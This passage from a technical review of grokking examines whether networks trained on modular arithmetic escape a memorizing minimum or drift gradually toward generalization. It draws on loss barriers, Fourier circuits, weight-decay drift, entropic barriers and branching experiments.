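The appendix makes it unclear which plots this affects. Notsawo and colleagues repeat the curves there for several training fractions and for the permutation task, and the captions give the direction as θ* − θt but don't mention rescaling. If they left those directions unscaled, α = 1 is exactly the grokked network and the curves are true straight-line tests. But their description of the method includes the rescaling, and they report no barrier heights, so the published results do not give a barrier in any of the three senses that depend on a baseline. They also warn that a one-dimensional view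 of so many weights should be read carefully. For instance, they saw no obstacles along a random direction.

### Two minima without an escape

Suppose that the unscaled line between a memorizing checkpoint and the grokked network does have a bump. Training need not have climbed it. The four-weight network from the first section can show this once its two hidden units read different features:

f = a1·b1·x1 + a2·b2·x2.

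Let x1 be a memorized lookup, which gives the correct answer on the training data and an unrelated number on the test data. Let x2 be the general rule, which gives the correct answer on both. Each has a mean square of 1. Write m = a1·b1 for the strength of memorization and g = a2·b2 for the strength of the rule. The squared-error losses are then

training loss = (1 − m − g)², and test loss = (1 − g)² + m².

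On the training data, x1 and x2 are equal, so the training loss behaves as it did before. It stays at zero along the quarter circle from the pure memorizer (1, 1, 0, 0) to the pure generalizer (0, 0, 1, 1), and it peaks at 0.25 halfway along the straight line between them. On that line, m = (1 − s)² and g = s², so the test loss falls steadily from 2 to 0.

The training loss has two minima along this line, and only one of them also minimizes the test loss, as Notsawo and colleagues report. But the training run went around the loss barrier between them rather than escaping from a minimum.

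Showing that training escaped a valley requires evidence about the route it took, and Notsawo and colleagues provide some. Even after the training loss had reached zero, it periodically spiked and fell back, and the weights jumped at the same moments. Earlier work had named these events slingshots. Because the training loss rises during a slingshot, the plateau in such a run does not necessarily provide an unbroken low-loss path. However, a spike can end in the same valley where it began. When Notsawo and colleagues capped the size of the gradient, the spikes shrank, and the model still generalized, but later. Nanda and colleagues found that many of their one-layer transformers grokked without any slingshots. The spikes may speed up grokking in some runs, but they do not seem necessary for it.

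Notsawo and colleagues also measured curvature. Between slingshots, the smallest curvature was generally close to zero and the largest was high, which suggests a valley with steep sides and a nearly level floor. They describe the network as crossing a "perturbed valley of bad solutions". The network can travel along a valley floor without climbing, but their paper also describes a closed basin, which the network would have to climb to leave.

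The companion blog post, *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), links the escape account to mode connectivity. It describes zero-loss solutions as islands that trap a network when they are far apart, but that grow and merge as the network gains surplus weights. The transformer had about 400,000 weights, and there are only 9,409 ordered pairs of numbers to add modulo 97, so by this description merged islands seem at least as likely as isolated ones.

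Long delays can also occur where no barrier is possible. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, found grokking in logistic regression, whose loss is convex. On a straight line between any two parameter settings, a convex loss never exceeds the linear interpolation of its endpoint values, so the barrier is zero against both the moving and the worse-endpoint baselines. The delay came from nearly flat directions, where the gradient is tiny and training slows. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) describes another case, in which the test loss decays more slowly than the training loss because the gradients depend only on the training data.

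Other work makes a better case for a real escape, though in different settings or with different measurements. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies deep linear networks that stall at a solution whose rank is too low and capture only one of the two patterns in the data. Noise eventually pushes them out, and training and test error drop together. During the stall, training error is still well above its final level, unlike on the plateau in modular arithmetic. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) studies transformers that learn six operations modulo 97, and proposes that "curvature barriers" build up until the network escapes. Its evidence is a measure of how much the result of two gradient steps depends on their order, which tracks curvature near the network but does not give the loss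 between two checkpoints. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhang and colleagues in which training loss decreased monotonically across the transition, which counts against a climb.

Weight decay complicates the word "escape" further, because it moves the network but is not part of the plotted loss. Training therefore does not necessarily stop at a minimum of the training loss. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) conjectures that the memorizing solution is stable only below a critical weight decay of about 1 in its setup. Above that value, no barrier would hold the network in place. The critical value cannot be universal, since Nanda and colleagues observed grokking at 0.3.

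### The circuit that grows during the plateau

The strongest evidence about what happens on the plateau comes from inside the network. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer for 40,000 epochs on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs modulo 113. They then worked out the algorithm that it had learned. In outline, the network converts addition into rotation around a circle:

1. The embedding turns each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and does the same for b.
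2. The attention and later layers multiply these values to get cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching sine.
3. For every candidate answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum.

A single frequency k separates the candidate answers poorly. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so the sum of its two scores is far below the correct answer's. The main network used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of them from the outputs, the loss rose sharply. Deleting everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%.

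They turned these deletions into two measures for checkpoints throughout training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies (and a constant) remain in the outputs, so it falls when the Fourier circuit can do the task by itself. Excluded loss is the training loss after they remove the key frequencies. It rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit for answers it had memorized.

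| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

Training loss also stayed flat during circuit formation, so for about 8,000 epochs the network gave the same training answers while it shifted from memorization to the Fourier circuit. The sum of the squared weights fell gradually in that period and sharply during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues infer that weight decay drives the shift, because the finished circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorization requires. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularization.

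The rise in excluded loss is evidence against the view that the network stays at a memorizing minimum before escaping, because excluded loss would not rise while the network stayed there. There could still be a bump in the loss along the straight line, as there is in the four-weight example, where the rule also replaces the lookup gradually.

The two studies examined different runs, so their results should be combined with some caution. Four other runs of the main network, with different random seeds, also finished memorizing at around epoch 1,400, but they formed and cleaned up their circuits at different times. Nanda and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers, the depth that Notsawo and colleagues used, and these learned Fourier circuits too. In the one that Nanda and colleagues traced, the excluded loss changed smoothly before grokking, although slingshots made the training curves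 harder to read. The measures are also limited because they rely on the final network's key frequencies and edit the network's outputs. They do not measure the loss at any other point in weight space.

Later work also found that the general solution is partly present before it shows in test accuracy. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) takes the phases (the horizontal shifts of the waves) from the weights of small non-transformer networks and builds idealized models from them. The idealized models built from checkpoints that had fitted the training set but not yet generalized reached substantial accuracy.

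In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the distinction between the two solutions even less clear. They trained a network with one hidden layer on 75% of the sums modulo 23. During memorization, every hidden unit strengthened a mixture of frequencies that together formed a "perturbed Fourier solution", which fitted only the training data and its mirror images (b + a for a + b). In the next stage, each unit's strongest frequency kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and test loss fell sharply. After about step 10,000, weight decay dominated and slowly completed the generalization. Memorization here looks more like a noisy early version of the final circuit than a separate one. The weights also grew during the first stage of generalization, whereas in the transformer they shrank during circuit formation.

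This hidden growth depends on the task. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared modular addition with a task from physics, in which a small image network labels 16-by-16 grids of up and down spins as ordered or disordered. They induced grokking in both by enlarging the initial weights. In modular addition, the units became steadily more specialized in single frequencies throughout the plateau. In the spin task, the network's representation of the relevant quantity, the grid's energy, did not improve until generalization began. Before that, the weights mostly shrank toward zero. A flat test curve can therefore accompany either a growing circuit or little more than weight decay.

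### Basins and algorithms

The circuit findings led to an online dispute about what a basin is. One writer argued that the network implements both algorithms at once, to different degrees, because the general circuit develops while memorization still determines the answers. The writer therefore objected to the common picture in which a network reaches the bottom of a memorization basin and then wanders until it finds a way into a basin for the general algorithm. The visible shape of the loss would mostly reflect whichever algorithm currently has more influence on the output, so training could be descending toward the other algorithm without visibly leaving a basin. On this view, low-loss basins do not correspond one to one with algorithms.

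The writer thought the general circuit began to form at about the start of training. The measurements support a later date for the transformer, whose restricted loss stayed high for the first 1,400 epochs. The mixture of frequencies that He and colleagues saw during memorization fits the early date better, but they studied a different kind of network.

A critic replied that the argument used "basin" too loosely. The critic defined a basin as a set of networks related by internal symmetries, which therefore share intermediate representations as well as answers. Under this definition, a network with a half-built Fourier circuit and a full lookup table runs a different algorithm from one with a finished circuit and half a table, so each blend has its own basin and the network passes through dozens of them before cleanup ends. The critic also described the zero-loss set as a mostly connected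 system of canyons, joined by straight and winding paths.

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Both sides accept that the circuit grows gradually, and neither needs the network to climb over a loss barrier. The critic defines basins so that they match algorithms, so no experiment on grokking could show otherwise. The definition becomes testable only with a further claim, such as the conjecture by Lubana and colleagues that a barrier implies different mechanisms, together with the less secure converse that different mechanisms imply a barrier. Another participant cited that work and the BERT clusters as evidence that basins match mechanisms. The reply was that both studies found this only for straight lines, not for curved paths.

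"Basin" can also mean basin of attraction, as it does for Notsawo and colleagues, and experiments can test for basins in this sense without measuring a barrier. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) transplants the direction of one run's weight vector into another, independently trained run, in varying proportions and with the overall length fixed. For a wide range of proportions, the final circuit resembled the receiving run's, then over a narrow range it switched to resemble the donor's. This sharp boundary between two training outcomes does not require a ridge of high loss, just as rain falling on either side of an almost level watershed can end up in different seas.

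### Barrier profiles that would separate the views

The accounts are easier to tell apart if we compare checkpoints from early in the plateau, late in the plateau and after grokking, all from the same run. In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, these could come from around epochs 1,400, 9,400 and 14,000. The table gives the training-loss barriers expected under each account along unscaled straight lines. These entries are inferred from the arguments, not measured.

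| View | Early to late plateau | Late plateau to grokked | Early plateau to grokked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from one memorizing minimum | Little or none | Clear barrier | Clear barrier |
| Gradual change within one low-loss region | Depends on distance and curvature | No higher than for equally distant plateau pairs on a similarly curved route | Highest if the route curves |
| A basin for each blend, with barriers between mechanisms | Barrier | Barrier | Barrier |

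In the four-weight example, the highest training loss on the straight line between two networks separated by an angle Δ on the quarter circle is sin⁴(Δ/2). If the early checkpoint is at 0°, the late one at 45° and the grokked one at 90°, the barrier is about 0.02 from early to late and from late to grokked, but 0.25 from early to grokked. Doubling the angle makes the barrier about 12 times as high, even though the network changes gradually along the whole route. A single tall barrier between a memorizing checkpoint and a grokked one is therefore weak evidence of an escape, and the barriers between successive checkpoints are more informative.

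The pairs of checkpoints need to be matched by distance in weight space as well as by time. The transformer's sum of squared weights fell fastest during cleanup, so the weights may move much farther in 4,000 epochs across the transition than in 4,000 epochs of the plateau. If a barrier appears only across the transition, even at matched distances, that would favour an escape from a memorizing basin, though a sharper bend in the training path could also produce one. Barriers of similar height within the plateau would count against a single memorizing basin, but they would fit both gradual movement along a curve and a separate basin for each blend of memorization and generalization.

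Low barriers throughout are also plausible. If the memorizing network is a noisy version of the generalizing one, as in the experiment by He and colleagues, each hidden unit already carries the frequency it will keep, and moving along the straight line mainly removes the others. In the spin task, Manning-Coe and colleagues found that consecutive training steps pointed in nearly the same direction when they were most aligned. If a whole stretch of training were that straight, the line between its endpoints would stay close to the training path, and training loss would stay low along it.

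Test loss along the line is another way to check whether the network changes gradually. By epoch 9,400 the Fourier circuit is well developed, but memorization mostly hides it. If the change is gradual, test loss should therefore start to fall soon after the line leaves a late-plateau checkpoint, and later on a line from an early one. If the late checkpoint is still in a memorizing basin with no useful circuit, test loss should follow much the same curve on both lines.

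This comparison no longer requires training a network, because 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* provides weights saved every 100 epochs from two runs of a one-layer transformer. The first run, modulo 113, has 400 checkpoints over 40,000 epochs and uses the same 30% training fraction as the main run of Nanda and colleagues. The second run, modulo 53, has 200 checkpoints. The second run passed 99% training accuracy at epoch 93 and 90% test accuracy at epoch 1,637, with about 15 checkpoints saved in between.

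## Curved low-loss paths and slow drift during grokking

Two networks separated by a loss barrier on the straight line between them may still be joined by a curved low-loss path. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, searched for such paths between pairs of independently trained two-layer transformers that had already generalized on addition modulo 97. The search therefore explores the region where grokking ends and provides only indirect evidence about how a network gets there.

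### Moving one layer at a time

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) had introduced the search algorithm in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*. It starts at one trained network and works toward the other, one layer at a time. For each layer, it repeats four operations:

1. Move the layer's weights a small step toward their values in the destination network.
2. Rescale the weights around their mean so that their variance returns to its starting value.
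3. Train the network briefly to bring the loss back down.
4. Rescale again, and save the result as the next point on the path.

The rescaling is necessary because averaging shrinks weights. The average of two uncorrelated sets of weights with equal variance has half that variance, and the resulting network is hard to repair by training. The order in which the layers are moved matters most. Moving all layers at once works on a simple digit classifier but fails on larger image classifiers. Moving them in the order data flows through the network usually succeeds.

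For the arithmetic transformer, the search moved the embedding first, then the two transformer blocks, then the output layer. Within each block, it moved the three input matrices of each attention head before the feed-forward part. It made 400 moves per component, each followed by up to 400 rounds of training.

The result is a chain of networks, so there could be undetected barriers between neighbouring points. For three image classifiers, Tian and colleagues found that the training loss stayed low along the straight lines between neighbouring points. They describe no such check for the arithmetic transformer, although its moves were also small.

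They also found that older search methods were less reliable than the original reports suggest. In four attempts with Draxler and colleagues' chain method, the highest training loss on the path ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, compared with about 2.3 for an untrained network. They attribute some of Garipov and colleagues' results to a bug in the training script, which restricted the search to networks that were already close together.

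### Ten paths between generalizing networks

Tian and colleagues trained ten pairs of transformers and, for every pair, found a path along which the loss stayed below 0.0015 and the accuracy above 99.85%. They measured both on the full table of 9,409 sums, so every network on the paths, including those in the middle, got at most 14 sums wrong and had generalized. Because loss is never negative, an average below 0.0015 on the full table means the average on either half is below about 0.003.

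From these results they conjecture that all weights with a full-table loss of at most 0.0015 form a single connected region. Ten pairs are good evidence against two separate regions that training reaches equally often. In that case, the two networks in each pair would share a region in all ten pairs only once in 1,024 experiments. Smaller separate regions are harder to rule out. A region containing a tenth of all trained networks would go unnoticed in about 14% of such experiments. The search also cannot detect regions that training never reaches.

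In a second experiment, they joined two networks on the training half of another task, x^y modulo 97. They don't give the validation accuracy of these endpoints, so the path may join two memorizing networks. They report no path from a memorizing network to a generalizing one.

No low-loss path can exist on the full table, because the memorizing endpoint has a high loss there. On the training half, the run itself is nearly such a path. In the baseline run, training accuracy reached 100% at around epoch 1,000. Training loss then fell, with some spikes, from about 0.002 to 0.0002 by the time validation accuracy approached 99%. A path search could show whether a path without the spikes exists.

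The routine above keeps each layer's variance fixed, so the algorithm would need a second one if the weights had shrunk between the two checkpoints. Tian and colleagues have one that moves the weights toward zero while training keeps the loss low. They used both routines in sequence to join image classifiers trained with different amounts of weight decay.

### Regions that only partly overlap

Tian and colleagues explain grokking through two low-loss regions, one for the training half of the data and one for the validation half. A network that has generalized is in both. During grokking, the network first enters the part of the training region outside the validation region, and only later reaches the overlap. They see this misalignment, which depends on the architecture and the data, as the primary cause of grokking. They consider learning rate, weight decay and initialization secondary because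 these only affect the route the network takes.

Much of this account is true by definition. A network with low training loss and high validation loss is inside the region of low training loss and outside the region of low validation loss, so every plateau implies that the two regions are misaligned. The account becomes testable when it predicts which data will produce grokking.

Their main test changed only how the data was split. They put each sum a + b in the same half as its mirror image b + a, and kept the halves equal in size. Across ten random seeds and splits, validation accuracy stayed low for the whole run. The loss spikes known as slingshots still occurred, so they do not guarantee grokking. Some Fourier frequencies also stood out, though less clearly than in a grokked network.

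The symmetric split also reduces the information in the training half. About half of the validation sums have their mirror image in the training half under a random split, but none do under the symmetric split. Tian and colleagues measured this information as coverage, the share of unordered pairs with at least one version in the training half.

| Training data | Coverage | Grokking |
|---|---|---|
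| Random 50% of the table | 0.747 | Yes |
| Random 45% | 0.695 | Yes |
| Random 40% | 0.637 | No |
| 50%, with 60% of mirror pairs kept together | 0.680 | Yes |
| 50%, with 70% of mirror pairs kept together | 0.648 | No |
| 50%, with all mirror pairs kept together | 0.500 | No |

Both ways of reducing coverage stop grokking somewhere between 0.64 and 0.70, so a shortage of distinct examples explains the result at least as directly as the shape of the regions does. The overlap consists of networks that fit the whole table and is essentially the same for every split, so it cannot explain why training stopped reaching those networks.

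The threshold also depends on the training recipe. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, the model grokked when trained on a random 30% of the sums modulo 113, a coverage of about 0.51, with a weight decay of 1. Tian and colleagues used no weight decay in these runs, so a model trained on the symmetric split might grok under stronger regularization.

In a second test, Tian and colleagues varied the amount of data by training on x^y modulo 1997 with both inputs below n, and raising n from 97 to 1997. For each n, they swept a grid of 121 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. A run counted as memorization if only its training accuracy ended above 95%. If validation accuracy also ended above 95%, the run counted as grokking if validation accuracy was below 50% when training accuracy first reached 95%, and as ordinary learning otherwise.

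As n grew, memorization disappeared and ordinary learning became more common, which they interpret as the two regions becoming more aligned. No run grokked, but when they lowered the modulus to 997, which they consider an easier task, grokking appeared at n = 197, 397 and 597.

Tian and colleagues measured the counts but inferred the alignment. More examples usually make memorization harder and generalization easier, whatever the shape of the regions. Their schedule also gave the smallest dataset 150,000 updates and the largest about 62,000, so some networks may not have had time to memorize. They also trained networks to lower the training loss while raising the validation loss. The networks did this easily at n = 97 but achieved neither goal at n = 1997, which Tian and colleagues concede could reflect a general failure to train.

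The conjecture that there is a single connected region supports their picture of the landscape, but the explanation of grokking does not depend on it, because a run can pass from memorization into the overlap even if separate regions exist elsewhere.

### Drift toward smaller weights

After a network has fitted the training data, something must still move it into the overlap. Tian and colleagues point to the training loss itself. They used cross-entropy, which stays above zero even when every training answer is correct, so its gradient keeps changing the weights. Weight decay can also move the network. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, and Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, give similar accounts of how it does so. Both analyse gradient descent with very small steps on

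L(θ) + λ‖θ‖²,

where L is the training loss, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of weight decay. The weights then move according to

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) − 2λθ.

At first the loss gradient dominates and quickly brings the network to the zero-loss set, the set of all weights that fit the training data exactly. There the loss gradient vanishes. If weight decay pulls the network slightly off the set, the loss gradient pushes it back almost at right angles. Only the pull along the set remains:

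dθ/dt ≈ −2λ·P(θ)θ,

where P(θ) keeps the directions in which the loss stays at zero. The network moves in whichever of these directions shrinks its weights fastest. The speed is proportional to λ, so the drift takes a time of order 1/λ. Boursier and colleagues prove that training separates into these two phases as λ approaches zero.

In this theory, the combined objective never increases, so if a run starts with weights θ₀ on the zero-loss set, its training loss never exceeds λ‖θ₀‖². For small enough λ, training therefore follows a low-loss path from memorization to generalization.

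Musat's smallest example is a linear model that learns to add from the single sum 1 + 1 = 2. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its weights start at (−1, 1). The loss gradient raises both weights equally, to about (0, 2), which fits the one training example but doubles x₂ and ignores x₁. Weight decay then moves the weights along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 until they are close to (1, 1), which is ordinary addition. For test inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, the test loss during the drift is about 2e^(−4λt), where λ is the weight decay, so making λ ten times smaller makes generalization take ten times as long. The training loss is zero along the straight line from (0, 2) to (1, 1).

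In this example the test loss starts to fall at once, so there is no real plateau. A small change to the four-weight network from the last section produces one. In the original version, the lookup and the rule need equally large weights, so weight decay favours neither. Suppose instead that the rule's feature is twice as strong:

f = a₁·b₁·x₁ + 2·a₂·b₂·x₂.

Let m = a₁b₁ and g = 2a₂b₂ be the strengths of the lookup and the rule, with a₁ = b₁ and a₂ = b₂. On the zero-loss set m + g = 1, and the sum of the squared weights is 2 − g. It falls from 2 to 1 as the rule takes over. The drift equation becomes

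dg/dt = 4λ·g(1 − g)/(1 + g).

While g is tiny, it grows exponentially but has almost no effect on the output. If g starts at one millionth, it reaches 0.1 after a time of 2.9/λ and 0.9 after only another 1.6/λ. Steady drift at zero training loss can therefore produce a long plateau followed by a fairly quick rise. The zero-loss set is curved here, so the straight line from the pure lookup to the pure rule still has a training-loss barrier of 0.25. Such a barrier in a real network would therefore not refute the drift view.

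Musat also simulated addition modulo 37 in a network with 512 hidden units. At every step of the simulation, the second layer was the smallest one that fitted the training data exactly. The first layer, W₁, then followed the gradient of

R(W₁) = λ‖W₁‖² + λ·Tr(Yᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y),

where H holds the hidden activations and Y the correct answers. The first term is the cost of the first layer's weights, and the second is the cost of the smallest second layer that fits. Training loss was zero throughout, yet test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and became perfect after about 2,000. The embeddings also formed the circles of the Fourier solution. The dataset contained each unordered pair once, and 70% of the pairs were in the training set. This amounts to a symmetric split with a coverage of 0.70, so keeping mirror images together does not prevent delayed generalization when enough pairs remain.

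Small networks that Musat trained in the ordinary way also followed the predicted direction, most closely while they were grokking. But Musat's proofs cover squared loss, whereas most grokking experiments use cross-entropy, which never reaches exactly zero at finite weights. Tian and colleagues' baseline transformer grokked without weight decay, so the remaining cross-entropy gradient may have been enough to move it. However, they also used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and also regularizes the network.

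The predicted timing matches experiments only roughly. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) cites a fit by Kataria to 384 configurations of small networks, in which the time to grok was proportional to λ^(−0.64). Under this fit, making weight decay ten times weaker lengthens the delay about 4.4 times, not the 10 times that pure drift predicts. The mismatch is only mild evidence against pure drift, because the theory holds only for very small λ and the fit leaves a quarter of the variation unexplained.

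### The volume of generalizing solutions

A low-loss route might exist and still be so narrow that training rarely finds it. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, looked for such a bottleneck by measuring entropy, the logarithm of the volume of weight space that has a given training loss and test accuracy:

S = ln V(training loss, test accuracy).

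*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) used a one-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 67. Random sampling would almost never hit the rarer combinations, so the paper adapted the Wang–Landau method from physics. This method runs a random walk that favours combinations with a small estimated volume, and it updates the estimates until the walk visits all combinations about equally often. The estimates then approximate the true volumes.

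For the two tasks that grokked, x + y and x² + y, the volume did not dip between memorizing and generalizing networks at low training loss. Generalizing networks also took up far more volume than memorizing ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that neither entropy nor training loss creates a barrier between the two. They compare the plateau to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to settle into order. In this analogy, the optimizer lowers the training loss so quickly that the network gets stuck in a disordered state, and tiny gradients then slow its progress toward generalization.

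*How to explain grokking* (2024) argues the opposite, that the delay comes from crossing an entropy barrier. It borrows a formula from chemistry in which the reaction rate is proportional to e^(−β(F₁ − F₀)), where F₀ and F₁ are the free energies of the initial and transition states. Free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy, so if memorizing solutions fill a large volume, F₀ is low and the delay is long. More training data shrinks that volume, which would explain why larger training sets shorten the delay. Zhang and colleagues measured volumes for their transformer and found no narrow transition state, which counts against this account for that model.

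Their measurement combines all networks with the same training loss and test accuracy, wherever they are in weight space, so it does not test connectivity. Networks with 50% test accuracy could be plentiful but far from the memorizing networks that a particular run reaches. The sampler can also travel between the two groups through networks with high training loss. The result shows that half-generalizing solutions are not rare, but not whether an easy path leads to them from a given checkpoint.

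Zhang and colleagues also built an optimizer, WanD, that seeks large volumes using only the training loss. It solved modular addition in about 2,000 steps with almost no plateau, while the weight norm grew to about 175. In another experiment, they had suppressed grokking by holding the norm at 30. Generalization therefore does not require a small or shrinking norm, although norm minimization can explain the drift under weight decay.

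*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* tests the glass comparison on training runs for x² + y. The distance the weights moved in each 20-epoch window fell from about 1 to 0.01 within the first 100 epochs and approached 0.0001 by the end of training. The path within each window became almost straight. This looks like slow movement along a channel, as the drift view predicts, but a channel that is straight over 20 epochs could still curve over a plateau of thousands.

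### Escape from a metastable state

A metastable network resists small disturbances and leaves its current state only after a long wait. Xu argues in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* that memorizing networks are in such a state. The main evidence is Xu's measure of how much the order of two gradient steps matters. Let gA and gB be the gradients on two batches of examples, θAB the weights after a step on A and then one on B, and θBA the weights after the reverse order. With step size η, the measure is

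D = ‖θAB − θBA‖ / (‖η·gA‖·‖η·gB‖).

On an evenly sloping surface, the order makes no difference and D is zero. In all 12 grokking runs, which covered four operations, D rose sharply 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. It grew to at least 500 times its early value in these runs, compared with 30 to 50 times for two operations that never generalized.

D is an imperfect measure of curvature because it also depends on the size of the gradients. For small steps, its numerator is proportional to that size and its denominator to the square of it, so D doubles if both gradients halve and the curvature stays the same. Gradients shrink after memorization, which may explain part of the rise in D.

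Xu also confined the gradient during training to 16 directions that had dominated an earlier run, and no network generalized. Confining it to 16 random directions also prevented generalization. Removing only 75% of the gradient outside the dominant directions delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, while the same test with random directions delayed it by fewer than 50. So the network needs some movement outside its dominant directions, but this does not show that its loss has to rise along the way. Periodically pushing the network along directions in which the order of steps mattered did not speed up grokking, and neither did random pushes of the same size.

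The effect of the learning rate also counts against a noise-driven escape. If random variation between batches had to carry the network over a loss barrier, a lower learning rate would weaken that variation, and the wait should grow exponentially. Xu varied the learning rate 333-fold, and the average time to grok ranged from about 200 to 136,000 steps, a factor of 680, which is only somewhat steeper than proportional.

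Grokking can happen without random variation during training. The experiments in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* used the whole training set at every step and no dropout, and the networks still grokked late. Adding large random noise shortened the plateau, as did swapping about 1% of the weights within each layer. Xu's kicks didn't have this effect, perhaps because they were too small or too rare, or because the tasks differ.

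A network can also leave a memorizing solution without crossing a barrier, because that solution becomes unstable. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) compares two small constructed networks, one that gives each training example its own hidden unit and one in which examples share units according to a general rule. Both can have the same total curvature, but with enough data the rule-based network needs smaller weights. Gradient descent stays near a minimum only if the step size times the largest curvature is below 2, and in this construction the memorizing solution can become sharper as its weights shrink. Weight decay could therefore move a network along the zero-loss set until the memorizing solution is no longer stable.

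Harwani used sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favours flat regions by lowering the loss at nearby points where it is higher. On modular addition, this method alone produced flat networks that still only memorized. Combined with weight decay, it made grokking up to four times as fast, measured in epochs. Harwani proves that for some weight scales the memorizing solution is stable under gradient descent but unstable under sharpness-aware minimization. The network would then drift first and escape the memorizing solution afterwards, without having to climb over a loss barrier.

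### Low loss with rising curvature

Entropic barriers offer another way to combine the two views. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, asked why training stays near one solution when low-loss paths lead to others. They start from a valley with a level floor:

V(x, y) = ½·g(y)·x².

The loss V is zero everywhere on the floor, where x = 0, but the walls are steeper where g(y) is larger. Random variation between batches keeps knocking the network a little way up the walls. Where the walls are steep, each knock raises the loss more, and the slope pushes the network back toward wider parts of the valley. If the noise has strength T, averaging over x gives an effective loss along the floor of

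V_eff(y) = (T/2)·ln g(y).

Di Carlo and colleagues write T·ln g(y), but averaging the force gives half of that, which doesn't change the argument. The contributions from many steep directions add up. If the curvature rises by 10% in each of 1,000 directions, the effective barrier is about 48T, and the chance of finding the network at the top is about e^(−48) times the chance at the bottom. A path with no loss barrier can therefore be almost impossible for noisy training to cross.

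Di Carlo and colleagues found such rises in real networks. They connected image classifiers by paths without a loss barrier, using the chain method of Draxler and colleagues, and the curvature rose steeply away from both ends. They placed networks partway along a path and trained them with noisy gradient steps, returning them to the path after every 15 steps. The networks slid back to the nearer end, in one case even though the loss increased slightly on the way. Smaller batches and higher learning rates, which both add noise, made them slide faster. Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that similar curvature barriers may separate generalizing solutions from overfitted ones, but they did not test this.

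If this happens in grokking, both views could be partly right. Adding the weight-decay term to the noise term gives a rough effective loss along the zero-loss set:

U(y) = λ‖θ(y)‖² + (T/2)·Σ ln gᵢ(y),

where the sum runs over the steep directions. If the weights shrink fast enough along the route, U falls all the way and the network drifts, perhaps slowing where the valley narrows. If the curvature rises faster than the weight term falls, U has a hump, and the memorizing network is metastable even though its training loss never has to rise. The growth in Xu's measure before grokking could be a sign of such a narrowing.

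Evidence from grokking suggests that a hump is probably not the main cause of the delay. Networks trained without batch noise or dropout still grok late, even though the noise term vanishes when T is zero. More noise should also make a hump larger relative to the pull of weight decay, but in the experiments on x² + y, more noise shortened the plateau. Zhang and colleagues found no loss of volume between memorizing and generalizing networks, although their total volumes could miss a narrow passage on one route. A direct test would measure the curvature along a low-loss path from a plateau checkpoint to the grokked network, and repeat the training run with several batch sizes to see whether noise lengthens the plateau.

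## Branching runs before generalization appears

A grokking run ends at one of many networks that generalize, whether it drifts toward generalization or first has to escape memorization. Researchers can find out how early that outcome is fixed by copying the network partway through training, disturbing the copies slightly, and checking whether they still reach connected solutions.

### Branching in image classifiers

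Frankle and colleagues called their version of this test instability analysis. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different random data orders and image augmentations. They called the network stable at step k if the two finished copies were linearly mode connected by their 2-point threshold. Repeating the test for many values of k gives the earliest stable branching point.

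| Network | Dataset | Earliest stable branching point | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | Initialization | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Iteration 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Iteration 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

After these points, ordinary training noise no longer led the copies to solutions separated by a barrier. The copies still ended far apart in weight space, so they had not stopped moving.

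In this test the copies receive different noise at every step, so a barrier could come from the network's state at the branching point or from noise that accumulates later. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) isolated the first cause by changing one copy's weights once, at the branching point, and then training both copies on the same data in the same order. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at initialization was enough to produce a barrier at the end of training. Small changes made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. At the halfway point, only a change of about 10% of the initial weight scale produced a barrier.

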